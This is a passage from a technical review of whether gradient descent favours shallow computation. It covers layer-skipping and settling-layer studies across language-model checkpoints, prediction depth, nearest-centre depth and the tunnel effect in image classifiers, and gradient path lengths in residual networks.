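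Even so, these results are some evidence against the idea that training favours shallow computation. They are weaker evidence about where answers settle. In Pythia-410M the coordination is concentrated in fairly early layers, and in Pythia-6.9B the four-layer window with the strongest coordination is layers 3 to 6. Removing those layers raised perplexity from 19 to over 8,000, while removing layers 22 to 25, where coordination was weakest, raised it only to 40. A model could do complex computation in its lower half, have the answer by the middle, and still produce all the growth in the table. Amber-7B is an exception because its strongest windows are near the top, but removing them did little damage.

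### Skipping layers at different stages of training

In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one layer at a time at successive checkpoints and counted how often the model's top token changed. They used fixed text passages, with 4,608 predictions for each skipped layer, and did not skip the first or last layer.

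In six separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, skipping a layer changed the top token 29.0 per cent of the time at step 14,000 and 36.9 per cent at step 143,000. The rate rose in every copy. It also rose within each of five confidence bands, with the same cutoffs at both checkpoints, so the increase was not due to the later checkpoint making more low-confidence predictions.

Between the two checkpoints, the average update removed by skipping a layer grew from 0.39 to 0.59 relative to the residual stream. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the removed updates to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the output changed slightly less at the later one on average, though it changed more for the smallest perturbations. Skipping a layer therefore did more damage at the later checkpoint mainly because it removed a larger update.

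In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, the figure fell from 14.6 to 13.1 per cent on general text, and it also fell on mathematics and code. The relative size of the updates on general text stayed at 0.39. In the other four models in the main comparison, including the larger OLMo-2 13B, the figure rose on every kind of text tested. So dependence on individual layers often increases during training, but not always, and model size alone doesn't explain the exception.

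The location of the changes matters more here than their direction. If training were moving the decision towards the upper layers, those layers should become harder to skip. In nine of the eleven combinations of model and text, the largest share of the change was in the lowest third of the layers tested. In OLMo-2 7B, this was mostly a loss of sensitivity near the bottom. The experiment left out the last layer, so it provides no evidence about the jump.

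### Do answers really settle later?

Some of the similarity at early checkpoints means very little. Suppose an untrained network adds an update of length 1 at each layer, in unrelated directions. Ignoring the embedding, the stream after $l$ of $L$ layers has a cosine similarity of

$$\cos(h_l, h_L) = \frac{l}{\sqrt{l}\,\sqrt{L}} = \sqrt{l/L}$$

with the final one. Halfway up, that is already 0.71, and a large embedding vector at the bottom would make it higher still. This network knows nothing, yet its similarity rises smoothly with depth, because all the later states contain the earlier ones. If training then teaches the layers to make larger or more purposeful changes, similarity falls without any answer having moved.

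That rules out comparisons that start near the beginning of training, but not everything in the jump-rate table. OLMo-7B had already trained on nearly 500 billion tokens by the 20 per cent mark, and its jump still doubled after that.

The jump might be a change of format, though. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, of which the first determines the next token and the second is working space that the unembedding ignores. The last layer receives (3, 4), clears the working space and passes on (3, 0). The cosine between them is 0.6 and the displacement is 0.2, nearly twice the largest jump in the table if the layer before did nothing. The top token is the same before and after. (The final normalisation makes the model more confident, because the first dimension is now the whole vector.)

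Some evidence suggests that real jumps are partly like this. Shibata and colleagues found a jump in a LayerSkip version of Llama, whose middle layers were trained to predict tokens through the model's own unembedding. An answer can therefore be readable well before a large turn at the end. Good performance also doesn't seem to require the jump, since models they trained with a penalty against it did at least as well on average.

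*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probes at a fixed middle layer became more accurate over pretraining in Pythia models of several sizes. It also counts cases in which Pythia-1.4B chose wrongly among six candidates while a probe picked the right one. Among these, cases where the model gave the right candidate less than one-sixth of the probability rose from 64 to 147 during training, even as the model made fewer errors. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint for these counts, so the counts aren't evidence that any particular layer improved. Still, the middle layers seem to have accumulated information while they were drifting away from the output.

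The unembedding also develops during training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that a model's hidden states can encode information about a task before its unembedding can express it. In Pythia, the unembedding reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining, about when Kim and Lim see coordination start to rise sharply. Logit-lens readings from before then therefore partly reflect how far the unembedding has developed, rather than how far the answer has. The jump grows much later, so the reorganisation can't be its cause.

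Training also changes which words a model predicts, so the average settling layer can be misleading even when the readout is perfect. Suppose an early checkpoint of a 32-layer model predicts common words like "the" at 60 per cent of positions, settling at layer 5 on average, and less common words at the other 40 per cent, settling at layer 20. Its overall average is layer 11. By the end of training, the model predicts less common words at 60 per cent of positions, and common and less common words settle at layers 4 and 18. The overall average has risen to 12.4 because more of the predictions are less common words. Someone who looked only at that average would conclude that answers were settling later, and would miss that both kinds settle earlier than before.

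*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) comes fairly close to following the same answers through training. It continued training language models on new facts and used the logit lens to track the right answer through the layers. At first, the middle and upper layers gave the right answer little probability. Later in training, it was often already prominent in the residual stream by the middle-to-later layers. For these facts, answers became readable in earlier layers as training went on, which is the opposite of what the similarity curves suggest. But a model that has not yet learned a fact has no correct answer to settle, so at least part of this shift comes from learning the facts.

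No published study seems to have tracked tuned-lens settling layers, or an equivalent from trained probes, from checkpoint to checkpoint, but some come close. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) applied probes to 290 checkpoints of BERT models, using a method that learns how much to draw on each layer. The probes tested for linguistic properties such as parts of speech, most of which a model can represent without having settled on a word. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how OLMo-2-7B looks up facts stated in its prompt, at ten checkpoints. The depths at which this mechanism works shift during training and stabilise only late. Belrose and colleagues recorded Pythia-12B's answers at 143 checkpoints but applied the tuned lens only to the last one.

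### Comparing predictions that stay the same

The missing measurement would be fairly simple with public models. Choose two checkpoints of one model, both well past the stage at which the unembedding reorganises, and run them on the same text. Keep only the positions where both checkpoints end with the same top token, and call this set $M$. Then train a separate tuned lens for each checkpoint, so that a change of format between them doesn't count as a change of answer, and find each position's settling layer under both. The average shift is

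$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{x \in M} \big(\ell^*_2(x) - \ell^*_1(x)\big)$$

where $\ell^*_1$ and $\ell^*_2$ are the settling layers at the earlier and later checkpoints. A positive value means that the same predictions settle later after more training. Repeating the calculation with the logit lens, and then with all positions instead of only the shared ones, would help to separate the explanations.

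| What training changed | Logit lens, shared predictions | Tuned lens, shared predictions | Tuned lens, all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When answers settle | Later | Later | Later |
| Only the format of the middle layers | Later | No change | No change |
| Only which tokens the model predicts | No change | No change | Later |

A real model would probably mix these patterns. The pattern in the second row would still be a problem for early exit through the model's own unembedding, so Wei and colleagues' practical conclusion could be right even if training never delayed an answer.

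Changes in confidence between checkpoints can also affect the measured settling layer. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, a settling layer defined by KL divergence may come later only because the final distribution is further from where the model starts. Top-token agreement avoids this problem but is sensitive to near-ties. One could keep only positions where the two checkpoints' final distributions are also close, or use a measure that Gupta and colleagues report alongside their main results, the last layer at which the final token's rank crosses a threshold such as the top five.

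The predictions shared by both checkpoints would not be a fair sample of all predictions. Tokens on which the earlier checkpoint already gives the same answer as the later one are likely to be easy, and easy tokens could settle in earlier layers as training continues while harder ones settle in later layers. Comparing a series of checkpoint pairs, each starting further into training, would gradually bring in the harder tokens.

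## Image classifiers and the claimed bias towards minimal depth

Experiments on image classifiers first led researchers to argue that gradient descent prefers shallow solutions, and people who debate speed priors in AI alignment have since drawn on the results. These networks sort pictures into a short list of classes, such as the ten in the CIFAR-10 dataset, which include birds, frogs and trucks. Each training image has one label, and training usually continues until the network classifies nearly all the images correctly. This makes it easier to tell when an image classifier has an answer than when a language model does.

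### Prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth, a settling layer with an unusual readout. A layer's answer for an image is the most common label among the 30 training images whose vectors at that layer are closest to the image's own. The prediction depth is the first layer where this answer matches the network's final answer and does so at every later layer, counting the raw pixels as layer 0.

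Suppose a network's final answer for a picture is "frog". Of the 30 nearest training images by raw pixels, 13 are deer and 10 are frogs, so the vote at layer 0 gives "deer". "Frog" wins at layer 1 with 14 votes, "cat" wins at layer 2 with 15, and "frog" wins at every layer from 3 on, so the prediction depth is 3. The vote has no weights to train, but it uses the labels of the training images, so it can produce an answer that the network itself has not yet decoded.

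Baldock and colleagues measured this in ResNet18, which has residual connections, and in VGG16 and a seven-layer MLP, which do not. In ResNet18, the average depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, higher for house numbers, higher again for CIFAR-10, and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Images with a depth of 0 looked typical of their class, while images whose answer settled only at the output were confusing or mislabelled. An image's depth was also fairly consistent across designs and repeated training runs.

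### Easy images come first

Baldock and colleagues count an image as learned at the training step when the network reaches its final answer for that image and no longer changes it. Images with lower prediction depths were learned earlier on average, in all three designs and on all four datasets. When 40 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images had random labels, VGG16 at first classified those images by what they showed, and only later learned the wrong labels. In the finished network, the true class likewise led the votes in the lower layers, and the wrong label won in the higher ones.

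Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, explain the order of learning without mentioning depth, so that order alone doesn't show that gradient descent tries shallow solutions first and uses more layers only for what is left over. Gradient descent averages the gradients of many examples, so a change that helps many of them at once gets a larger update. In their simplest illustration, each of four training examples has one feature of its own and one that all four share. The shared feature's part of the average gradient is four times as large as any other feature's. On this account, an example is easy to learn because it has a lot in common with the others.

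To test this, they sorted images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into easy ones, which a ResNet-50 reliably learned early, and hard ones, which it learned late. When they trained a network on a single image at a time, it learned easy images no faster than hard ones. A network trained only on hard images classified 17 per cent of the easy ones correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on other easy images. If gradient descent learned simple rules before complex ones, a network with rules complex enough for the hard images should also have classified the easy ones correctly.

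Chatterjee and Zielinski did not measure prediction depth. But if a network can compute the features that many images share in only a few layers, their account would explain why the images it learns first also settle at lower layers. Neither the order of learning nor the depth at which images settle would then be evidence of a bias towards shallow computation.

### Training without a margin

Baldock and colleagues also changed the training to see whether the depths would move. They had noticed that images with low prediction depths tend to have large output margins, meaning a large gap between the two highest logits. So they trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 images and a loss that stops pushing as soon as the answer is right. With $z_i$ for the logit of the correct class, this loss is

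$$\ell = \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i)$$

This loss is zero if a picture of a horse gets logits of 2.001 for "horse" and 2 for "deer". With cross-entropy, the loss would be 0.69, and training would keep pushing the two logits apart. Noisy updates also tend to widen margins, so the researchers tried using the full dataset at every step instead of small random batches, with a very low learning rate.

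| Loss | Images per update | Accuracy (%) | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 256 | 87.6 | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | 4,096 | 86.7 | 11 |
| Zero-margin | 256 | 83.9 | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin | 4,096 | 69.5 | 0.0002 |

Only the last combination made the classes separate late. In that network, the votes were barely more accurate than an untrained network's until the last few layers.

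All four runs used the same architecture and images, and the loss depended only on the final output. So neither the architecture nor the need to fit the data forces a classifier to separate its classes early, and something in ordinary training helps cause it. Early separation appears to be a side effect of a pressure towards confident answers. But the late-separating network is a poor comparison, because its accuracy was 69.5 per cent on a task where guessing gives 50, and its lower layers may have learned very little. Baldock and colleagues note that many unknown factors may contribute, and they offer no mechanism.

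### Nearest-centre depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, made the claim about shallow solutions explicit. At each layer $l$, they average the vectors of all the training images in class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_{l,c}$, and then assign each image to the class with the closest mean:

$$\hat{h}_l(x) = \arg\min_c \|f_l(x) - \mu_{l,c}\|$$

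Here $f_l(x)$ is the vector for image $x$ at layer $l$. If the mean for cats is (0, 0) and the mean for dogs is (4, 0), an image at (1, 3) is classified as a cat, because it is 3.2 from the cat mean and 4.2 from the dog mean. The nearest-centre depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training images. If no layer meets that threshold, the depth is the total number of layers. Unlike prediction depth, which is measured for a single image, nearest-centre depth describes a whole network and dataset.

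Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks and MLPs without residual connections for 500 passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, every network with at least eight hidden layers placed nearly every training image closest to the mean of its own class from the eighth layer up. Adding layers barely changed the nearest-centre depth. The researchers' minimal depth hypothesis is that each dataset has some depth $L_0$, regardless of how many layers the network has, beyond which the classes are already separated in every layer.

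The evidence does not support the word "minimal". Galanti and colleagues say that the depth they find is not necessarily the lowest that would work. A constant depth would also arise if every layer separated the classes as much as it could and full separation happened to take eight layers. Such a network would finish early because its lower layers do a lot, without any pressure against using the upper ones.

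Wrong labels increase the depth. In a network with ten hidden layers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, randomising 2 per cent of the labels raised the depth from 5 to 10 with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The threshold accounts for much of this increase. A layer that sorted every digit correctly by its shape would still disagree with nearly 2 per cent of the labels, which is more than the 1 per cent allowed. To pass, the network has to memorise almost half of the wrong labels. The depth of 10 therefore shows where it memorises them, and correctly labelled digits may separate as early as before. On CIFAR-10, with 10 or 25 per cent of labels randomised and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the depth rose only from 5 to 6.

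During training, the upper layers all came to separate the classes at about the same epoch. The nearest-centre depth necessarily falls as this happens, because it equals the full number of layers until some layer passes the test.

### A bound on test error

The last layer of a classifier can separate its classes even when every label is random, so separation there doesn't indicate how well the network will do on new images. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, considers depth for this reason. Galanti and colleagues use depth to derive a bound on the test error.

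They split the training data in half, train a network on the first half and guess its error rate $p$ on the second. They then give a share $p$ of the second half wrong labels and ask how many layers a network would need to fit both halves together. Suppose the trained network's nearest-centre depth is lower than that number of layers. If its error rate on the second half were much higher than $p$, its own answers would be a more heavily corrupted set of labels that it fits with fewer layers. More corruption should require more layers, so its error rate is probably not much above $p$. The full bound adds the probability that the trained network is not shallower, and it assumes that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over images and classes.

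The published bounds on error are 0.1 for MNIST, 0.2 for Fashion MNIST and 0.66 for a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the actual errors were 0.0075, 0.10 and 0.27. Older bounds for the same networks are in the thousands or far higher. The published bounds are too low, however, because the researchers choose a constant in the appendix that makes the main term $2p$ but then add only $p$. With $2p$, the CIFAR-10 bound would be 1.06, which rules nothing out. They also train networks to estimate how many layers are needed, and this estimate is too high whenever training misses a shallower solution.

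### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear classifier to every layer of several networks. They divided each network into an extractor, where accuracy climbs, and a tunnel, which begins at the first layer whose classifier reaches 95 or 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy. The table gives that layer for each threshold.

| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
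|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | 4 / 5 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 8 | 7 / 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 / 29 | 29 / 30 | 17 / 17 |

Making the MLP deeper only lengthened the tunnel, much as Galanti and colleagues found with nearest-centre depth. Early separation doesn't depend on weight decay, since neither these MLPs nor the networks in which Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth used it.

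Within the tunnel, the vectors for each class bunch together, and their rank (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary) falls towards the number of classes. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the rank in the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 updates of 128 images each, about a fifth of one pass over the data, and stayed low. The tunnel's weights also soon began to change less than the extractor's, and the boundary between the extractor and the tunnel stayed roughly constant.

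The split appears early by these two measures, but the network's answers may still settle later. Masarczyk and colleagues tracked rank and weights through training, not the accuracy of the linear classifiers, and a network can represent all its images along a few directions and still classify them badly. They leave open whether the low rank coincides with the classes becoming separable.

The tunnel also shows that a trained network can depend on layers its task does not require. VGG networks trained from scratch with fewer layers did about as well as the original, provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor. But resetting the tunnel's weights in a trained VGG-19 to their initial values sharply reduced accuracy. Without residual connections, an answer at layer 7 can reach the output only through all the later layers, so those layers have to learn to pass it on.

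The compression reduces accuracy on new data. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, then used linear classifiers on each layer to sort ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell after it. They also trained VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others. A new linear classifier for the first five reached 74.4 per cent accuracy from the end of the extractor, but only 56.1 per cent from the end of the tunnel. The upper layers therefore discard information that the current labels don't require, whereas a network that had simply finished early would leave its vectors unchanged in those layers.

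### Does an image's settling layer move?

We can know which images settle in early layers of a finished network without knowing whether images settle earlier as training goes on. Suppose a network learns one image at epoch 5 and settles it at layer 2, and learns another at epoch 60 and settles it at layer 9. If both images stay at those layers until training ends at epoch 160, the image learned first also settles in the earlier layer, but neither has moved to an earlier layer during training. If training pushed towards shallow computation, the second image should move to an earlier layer, perhaps layer 6, after the network has learned it.

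Baldock and colleagues report prediction depths for fully trained networks, so their results show only which images settle early. Comparing these depths with the order in which the network learns the images doesn't show whether training makes answers settle earlier, because that order is based on the network's output during training, not on its intermediate layers.

In the epoch-by-epoch curves from Galanti and colleagues, the upper layers came to separate the classes at almost the same time. If training gradually moved answers to earlier layers, we would expect layer 15 to separate the classes first, then layer 12, then layer 9. The steady boundary in VGG-19's weights also suggests that little moves after the first stages of training. But these measurements cover whole layers and datasets, so they could hide a modest shift in the harder images.

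### Theories of collapse

Late in training, classifiers often reach an extreme form of class separation called neural collapse. In the last layer, the representations of all images in a class converge to a single point, the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible, and the final weights line up with them. Deep neural collapse is the same pattern in earlier layers. If it were the most efficient way to lower the loss, that would help explain why the classes are separated in several consecutive layers.

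Deep neural collapse often doesn't give the lowest total loss. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) analyses the last few layers of a network under squared-error loss and weight decay. With at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, an arrangement that uses fewer directions has a lower total loss than deep neural collapse. The images of each class still shrink to a point in the last layer, but the points are less spread out than in deep neural collapse.

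Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth has this effect even without weight decay. They studied a stack of linear layers trained with cross-entropy. If each weight matrix has a total size of 1, spread evenly over $r$ directions, its size in each direction is $1/\sqrt{r}$, and multiplying five such matrices gives a result of total size $1/r^2$. Full collapse with ten classes uses nine directions, so the result is 1/81. With two directions it is 1/4, about 20 times as large. Larger logits make the network more confident, which lowers the loss if the correct class still has the largest logit. Full collapse remains a stable outcome, though, and very wide networks tend towards it.

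Both theories concern a preference for few directions, not for few layers. They also can't be used to predict where a network first separates its classes, because they assume the earlier layers can produce any vectors as input to the last few. In the linear model, gradient descent also ends with weights of the same overall size in every layer, so no layer is left unused.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, dropped that simplification and analysed whole networks with residual connections. They proved that, as the number of layers grows, the last layer approaches neural collapse when the weights minimise the regularised loss. The result assumes weight regularisation, classes of equal size and that identical inputs always have the same label. It describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent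 may not find, and it does not locate the layer where separation happens. As depth goes to infinity, the penalty on every layer except the final linear map drops out of the problem. One would expect this if the network worked in many small steps, because their total penalty shrinks as their number grows. If anything, such an optimum favours using all the layers.

### From images to text

A transformer can settle its answer early if it has few classes to choose from. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a 24-layer transformer that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows in its input. Across 272 datasets, 72.2 per cent of its predictions settled within roughly the first ten layers. The vectors behind those predictions kept changing substantially, especially near the top. The later layers also improved accuracy. On 72 of the datasets,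 a readout fitted separately to each layer scored 82.2 per cent near the bottom and 85.6 per cent at the end. Accuracy improved most for rows that were hard to tell apart from rows of other classes. These figures come from a finished model, so they don't show whether predictions came to settle earlier or later during training.

Language models choose from tens of thousands of tokens. Going from 10 classes to 100 shortened the tunnel in both VGG-19 and ResNet-34, but by only one layer in three of the table's four comparisons, so extrapolating to 50,000 classes would be rash. The number of dimensions is a firmer obstacle. Full neural collapse with $K$ classes needs at least $K - 1$ dimensions, and even the largest GPT-2 has far fewer dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary. The 2025 theorem requires even more dimensions for transformers, at least twice the vocabulary size plus two.

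Text also differs from most labelled images in that the same words can have many continuations. This breaks the assumption that identical inputs share a label, and it means no amount of training can bring the error close to zero. GPT-2 small's top token was right 39 per cent of the time in the Wikipedia test described earlier. No layer would come near a 2 per cent error, so the model's nearest-centre depth would be all 12 layers even if most of its predictions settled at layer 6.

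Two other differences seem less important. Language models see most of their training text once, while these classifiers see each image hundreds of times. Neural collapse develops only after the network has fitted its data, but the drop in rank in VGG-19 came within the first pass through the images. Many of the classifiers also lack residual connections. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed these connections from ResNets, accuracy levelled off two layers earlier, so their absence may exaggerate early separation but doesn't create it.

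The claim of minimal depth rests mainly on the finding that adding layers to a classifier does not change the depth it uses, and language models do not seem to behave that way. In the Qwen comparisons by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, larger models seemed to spread their work over more layers. If gradient descent favoured the fewest layers that suffice, the larger models, which are also wider, should have needed no more layers than the smaller ones.

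## How gradients travel through short paths in residual networks

A preference for few layers could come from how gradients reach the weights. In a residual network, part of the gradient passes back through many blocks, and part skips most of them. If the routes through few blocks carry most of the gradient, training might mainly teach computations that take few steps. A 2016 study of image networks found that these routes do carry most of it.

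### Eight paths through three blocks

Take a network with an input $h_0$ and three blocks, whose updates are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. Writing out the final stream in full gives

$$h_3 = h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2\big(h_0 + g_1(h_0)\big) + g_3\big(h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2(h_0 + g_1(h_0))\big)$$

A signal can go through each block or skip it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and $2^n$ for $n$ blocks. For the signal this is partly a figure of speech. Block 3 receives the sum of everything below it and, being nonlinear, does not process the parts separately. For the gradient, the split is exact. If $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $i$'s update with respect to its input, the chain rule gives

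$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_0} = (I + J_3)(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1$$

One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. If each $J_i$ were the number 0.5, the total would be $1.5^3 = 3.375$, made up of 1, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.125, so the longest path would supply less than 4 per cent of it. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) proves this expansion for any number of blocks and uses it to build a training method that adds the gradient from longer paths step by step.

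### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 54 residual blocks of two layers each plus a first and a last layer. They then deleted one block at a time. Accuracy changed noticeably only when they deleted a block that reduces the image's resolution. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

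With more deletions, the error of the residual network rose smoothly. Removing ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error was still only around 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the whole network. Deletion is much harder on long paths than on short ones. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $k$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

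Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 34 per cent of the paths through five blocks, 10 per cent of those through ten, and 0.04 per cent of those through 27. The network's tolerance of deletion therefore suggests that it relies mostly on short paths.

Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, although the network was never trained with its blocks in those orders. Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble of many shallow networks, which gets gradually worse as networks are removed.

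### Which paths carry the gradient

More than 95 per cent of paths go through between 19 and 35 of the network's 54 blocks. To find out how much gradient paths of each length carry, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back through $k$ randomly chosen blocks and through the skip connections everywhere else. They did this 1,000 times for each $k$. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as $k$ increased.

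They then multiplied the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers. These paths make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tests whether training needs the long paths. It trains a new network in which each batch of images uses only 23 of the 54 blocks, chosen at random, so the average path goes through 11.5 blocks. This network had an error rate of 5.96 per cent, not significantly different from the 6.10 per cent of a network trained in the usual way. So training does not need the long gradient paths. But the 23 blocks changed from batch to batch, so all 54 learned something, and the test does not show that the finished network needs only 23 of them.

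### A model with one number

A very simple model reproduces the measured range. Suppose that every block a gradient goes through multiplies it by $r$, and that skipping a block leaves it unchanged. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ paths of length $k$, so together they contribute $\binom{n}{k} r^k$. Over all lengths this adds up to $(1+r)^n$, and the share that comes from length $k$ is

$$\frac{\binom{n}{k} r^k}{(1+r)^n} = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}, \quad p = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

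This is a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Its mean is $np = nr/(1+r)$. The table gives the result for 54 blocks.

| $r$ | Mean path length, weighted by gradient | Within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1–9 |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 5–17 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11–25 |
| 1 | 27 | 20–34 |
| 2 | 36 | 29–43 |

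With $r = 0.25$, the model gives the range that Veit and colleagues found. If blocks did not shrink the gradient ($r = 1$), the typical path would go through half of them.

Both the model and the measurement add the sizes of the contributions as if they all pointed the same way. At $r = 0.25$, the total gradient would then be $1.25^{54}$, or about 170,000, times the gradient that arrives by the path that skips every block, which seems far too much for a network that trains well. If the contributions pointed in unrelated directions, their squared sizes would add, $r^2$ would replace $r$, and the mean path length would be 3.2 blocks. The effective paths may therefore be even shorter than the published range.

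### Paths may lengthen during training

Veit and colleagues measured a trained network, so their result can't show whether training had made the dominant paths shorter or longer. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue that training makes them longer. Their analysis, based on the physics of disordered magnets, leads to the same formula, in which the dominant path length is a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the depth and $\beta$ grows with the overall scale of the weights. Under a common initialization, $\beta$ is below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate at first. If $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 2 during training, the dominant length would grow from one-third to two-thirds of the depth.

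Littwin and Wolf also derive why the scale would grow. Once the short paths have learned what they can, most of the remaining gradient comes through longer paths. This gradient increases the scale, which gives longer paths still more weight. The evidence for this is thin. The scale did rise in a ten-layer network that learned to tell 50 clusters of points apart, but Littwin and Wolf did not measure path lengths, and their derivation starts from assumptions that they say do not hold in real networks. Still, the effect is consistent with the growing coordination between layers that Kim and Lim found in language models, and it is the opposite of a pressure towards shallow computation.

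Something similar may happen in transformers. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the gradient that reaches a token's embedding into a direct path, which skips every layer, and paths through attention and the MLPs. Through the direct path, the embedding learns which tokens tend to follow that token. Early in training, the MLP paths carry only this information too. Information about the wider context comes in later, as the attention outputs grow. The analysis assumes very small initial weights. It would help explain why GPT-2 small's top prediction after "Abraham" is "Lincoln" from the first layer on, since a model can learn that pair through its shortest path but can't learn context-dependent predictions that way.

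### Few steps, but at any height

Even if training does favour short paths, it doesn't follow that answers settle early. A preference for short paths is at most a preference for few sequential steps, wherever in the network they occur. In the three-block expansion, a path through block 3 alone is as short as a path through block 1 alone. In the binomial model, every block lies on paths that carry the same share of the gradient, 20 per cent when $r = 0.25$. A 54-block network whose first 43 blocks do nothing and whose last 11 do all the computation has gradient paths no longer than those of a network that uses only its first 11 blocks, but its answers settle in its last layers.

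A short gradient path can belong to a function that takes many sequential steps. Suppose a network simulates an orbit in 54 steps, each of which starts from the result of the last and changes the state by a modest amount. With $r = 0.25$, the mean path length is 10.8. If the same motion is divided into 540 smaller steps, with $r = 0.025$, the mean rises only to 13.2, an increase of about 22% for ten times as many steps. The mean path length depends mostly on how much the blocks change the state in total, and very little on the number of blocks.

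Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, replaced the function in each residual block with several that run in parallel. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42 per cent, while two 110-layer designs with the same number of parameters had error rates of 6.37 and 6.61 per cent. An eight-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37 per cent. So this task doesn't require most of the 110 layers as separate steps, but the comparison can't show how a 110-layer network uses the layers it has.

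Abdi and Nahavandi also suggest that the effective paths lengthen more slowly than the network does, because the gradient shrinks exponentially along a path. Exponential shrinkage isn't sufficient, since the binomial model has it too and the mean path length there still doubles when $n$ doubles. Their suggestion would hold if $r$ fell as blocks were added, which is roughly what happens in transformers.

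### Blocks that refine one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offer another explanation of the deletion results in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, one that doesn't treat the network as an ensemble. They propose that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the following blocks improve it without changing what each number stands for. A block can therefore work in many different shallow networks because its input is similar in all of them. If one block is removed, the next receives a slightly less accurate estimate. Blocks that read and write the same features can also be reordered without much harm.

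If this is right, a block's output should on average equal the value its group approaches, and its scatter around that value should shrink from block to block. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four groups of blocks. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups but not the fourth, and the scatter shrank in every group. If they used each group's last output as the target value, as seems likely, some of that shrinkage is automatic, since later blocks have fewer updates left before that output. They also reproduce pictures of what one filter in such a network responds to. In the first block, its nine strongest matches were three light sources and six shiny highlights, and by later blocks eight of the nine were highlights.

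Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a reason for gradient descent to produce refinement. If the updates are small, the final loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} g_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ is the loss one would get by applying the final classifier directly to $h_j$. Lowering the final loss therefore means making the terms of the sum negative, and a term is negative when the block moves the stream in a direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient at some block is (2, 0) and the block adds (−0.5, 1), its term is −1. In the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, updates did point against the gradient on average in every block, most clearly in the higher ones.

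In two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the stream by up to twice its own length, and removing the first one ruined the network. Higher blocks made small changes, and accuracy rose very gradually from one to the next. The images that late blocks corrected were often borderline, so a change of less than 10 per cent in probability was enough to flip the answer.

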